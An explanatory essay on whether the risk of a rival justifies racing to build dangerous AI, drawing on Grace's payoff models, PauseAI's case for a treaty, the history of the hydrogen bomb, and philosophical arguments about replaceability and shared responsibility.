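Even a real rival does not justify racing if winning is likely to be fatal. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. If neither builds, both get zero.

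| Chance that building destroys everything | Payoff from building alone | Payoff to each if both build | Payoff from letting the other build alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other, so both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

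The upper limit is so high because the game's payoffs make domination by the other player no better than destruction. If domination meant a loss of two units instead of ten, a player whose rival was building should join in only if the chance of destruction was below 50 percent. People who agree about the technical danger may therefore disagree about racing because they differ over how bad a rival's win would be.

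Grace also gives an example in which going slowly is best even though the danger is small and the rival is racing. Unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed, and a player who does the same has a 50 percent chance of finishing first. A player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose, but the rival gets half the benefit of that safety work. If the other 86 percent of unsafe outcomes are good, racing gives an 86 percent chance of a good future, whoever wins. Full safety work gives about 90 percent, even allowing for a 5 percent chance that the rival would misuse safe AI. Safety work would lose this advantage over racing if the rival ignored it.

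Grace concedes that these models probably aren't very good, and uses them only to show that the case for racing isn't obvious. She also argues that if the United States would slow down if it weren't for China, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to accept. And she notes that some valuable technologies, such as human cloning, have made little progress anywhere, even without a treaty.

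Some advocates of a pause take the rival more seriously than Grace does. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls the choice facing each country a prisoner's dilemma and warns that a national pause could let a less cooperative country go first, so it wants a treaty. It also discusses the objection that chips would keep improving during a pause. If their performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after a decade, and AI might then advance dangerously fast when the pause ended. PauseAI would restrict chip research too, which would require even wider agreement.

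### When the rival is real and close

The history of the hydrogen bomb makes it harder to argue that American restraint would have stopped the race. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the bomb, but President Truman went ahead in January 1950. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as foolishness, and would have carried on.

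That doesn't settle whether the United States had to hurry. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could have waited safely because it could have responded quickly to a Soviet test. His argument concerns a weapon that is dangerous only if someone uses it, so it is less reassuring about a technology that might cause a catastrophe the first time anyone builds it.

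Goldstein and Salib argue that a close rival is a reason to cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, when the opponent is ten miles from it, might reasonably run. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, a runner who cares only about the average result should prefer racing to canceling only if the chance of winning is above 80 percent.

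This comparison assumes that both sides can cancel and that each can check that the other has. If the opponent will race anyway, not racing means certain defeat. The argument also implies that a country with a large lead has the least incentive to cancel, although it could pause with the least risk of falling behind. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US–Chinese laboratory that would stay at the frontier, so that neither country could gain much by racing in secret. Each would still need to be confident that the other had no better system elsewhere.

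### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals and companies use the same argument to defend their own part in a dangerous project. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological warfare research because an equally good scientist would otherwise take it. If that is true, refusing the job doesn't prevent the research. Glover replies that the choice may have side effects, such as encouraging others to take or refuse similar work.

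Glover also warns against ignoring harms because they are small. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

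Later writers have given the argument from replacement more weight. William MacAskill, in "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014), uses it to defend taking a morally controversial but well-paid job in order to donate the money. But replacement is usually incomplete. When someone refuses a job, the employer may have to raise pay and so hire fewer people. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to pay, each refusal removes about half a job.

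The argument works for a developer only if its own crossing would replace the rival's. In the running example, the developer's crossing carries a 20 percent risk and the rival's carries 30 percent. Leaving aside the value of extra time, crossing first lowers the total risk if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to cross when the developer waits, and would not cross once the developer has. If the rival would cross either way, the developer only adds its own risk to the rival's.

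The argument also fails when everyone relies on it at once. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 30 percent chance of stopping. The chance that at least one of the other four continues is over 99 percent, so each developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would hardly change anything, even though nobody would build the technology if all five stopped.

Derek Parfit discusses a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, but Parfit holds that both act wrongly because together they kill him. To find who is responsible for a harm, he looks for the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Here that group is all five developers. The developers have a stronger excuse if a sixth would go ahead whatever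 they did, but then they need evidence about the sixth and can't just point to each other.

### Checking a claim about a rival

Anyone who hears that "someone worse will do it" can ask four questions:

- Who estimated the rival, and what do they gain from a high estimate? The Air Force expected a large Soviet missile force while it was seeking missiles of its own. In AI, Astral Codex Ten notes that some of the loudest people warning that safety rules would help China also want to sell it advanced chips, which would help it far more. Developers also have an interest in rating their rivals as reckless.
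- What evidence would lower the estimate? Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a rival program exists. If a search would have had a 70 percent chance of finding it and finds nothing, the probability should fall to 55 percent. If the search had only a 20 percent chance of success, the probability should stay at about 76 percent. An analyst who would not lower the estimate after any search is not basing it on evidence.
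- Who would act on a lower estimate? Before the project starts, its leaders should write down which findings would make them slow down or stop, and who has the authority to order it. The people doing the work should be free to learn of those findings and discuss them, as Rotblat was not.
- Do the rival's plans depend on this party's plans? The analyst should estimate the rival rate twice, once assuming that the cautious party races and once assuming that it visibly waits. Only the second estimate belongs in the timing equation. If the rival's officials justify their own speed by pointing to the cautious party's, a short pause that they can verify may be the best way to find out whether they mean it.
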